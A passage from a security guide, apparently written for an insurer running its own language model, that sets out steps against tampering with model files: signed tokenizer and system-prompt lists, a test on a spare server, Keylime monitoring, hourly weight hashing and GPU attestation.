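| 5. Monitor the servers with Keylime | Unapproved programs and altered libraries | Small | 15 days, then half a day per system update |
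| 6. Hash the weights in GPU memory every hour | Changes after loading, if they last until the next check | About 0.1% of GPU time | 20 days or more |

The first four steps take about 16 days, which comes to $12,800 if an engineer costs $800 a day. Approving later changes would take additional time. The four steps would catch the altered tokenizer from the earlier timeline before the service could load it.

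Step 3 takes longer than step 2 mainly because the insurer has to change how its staff work. The system prompt should move from a settings page into a signed file, with a second person approving each edit. Approval and signing should take only minutes. The start-up script then runs only if every part matches the signed list, and it rejects lists older than the current one.

Once step 4 is in place, the insurer should test it by tampering with a spare server. An engineer can change one byte of the tokenizer, add an unsigned prompt template, edit the system prompt and restore last month's release, restarting the service after each change. The service should refuse to start each time. The test takes about an hour and is worth repeating after every update to the checking software, in case the update has a bug like the one in version 1.0 of the signing library.

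Keylime comes later because it needs ongoing work. Its list of approved files has to include the model's folder and be revised with every system update. Before turning Keylime on, the insurer should decide who may take a server out of service at night.

Step 6 can wait in this case. An attacker would first have to get a program onto one of the servers, which steps 3 to 5 make harder, and the engineer would have to adapt research code to the insurer's serving software. If other people's programs share the GPUs, the insurer should turn on error correction straight away wherever it is optional, despite the small loss of speed, and start on step 6 sooner.

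On rented servers, the insurer would also have to consider what the cloud company's staff could do. A confidential VM with a GPU that supports attestation would limit this, again with some loss of speed. The insurer would need to compare the weight digest in the attestation with its own record and keep its list of acceptable firmware up to date.

If the insurer wanted a quantised model, it could round the signed weights itself, record the tool and settings, and sign the result. That would probably take another day or two, but it would avoid relying on a stranger's conversion. If the insurer later used the model to set health insurance prices in the EU, the system would count as high-risk, and the signed lists, check logs and test results would help to show compliance with Article 15.
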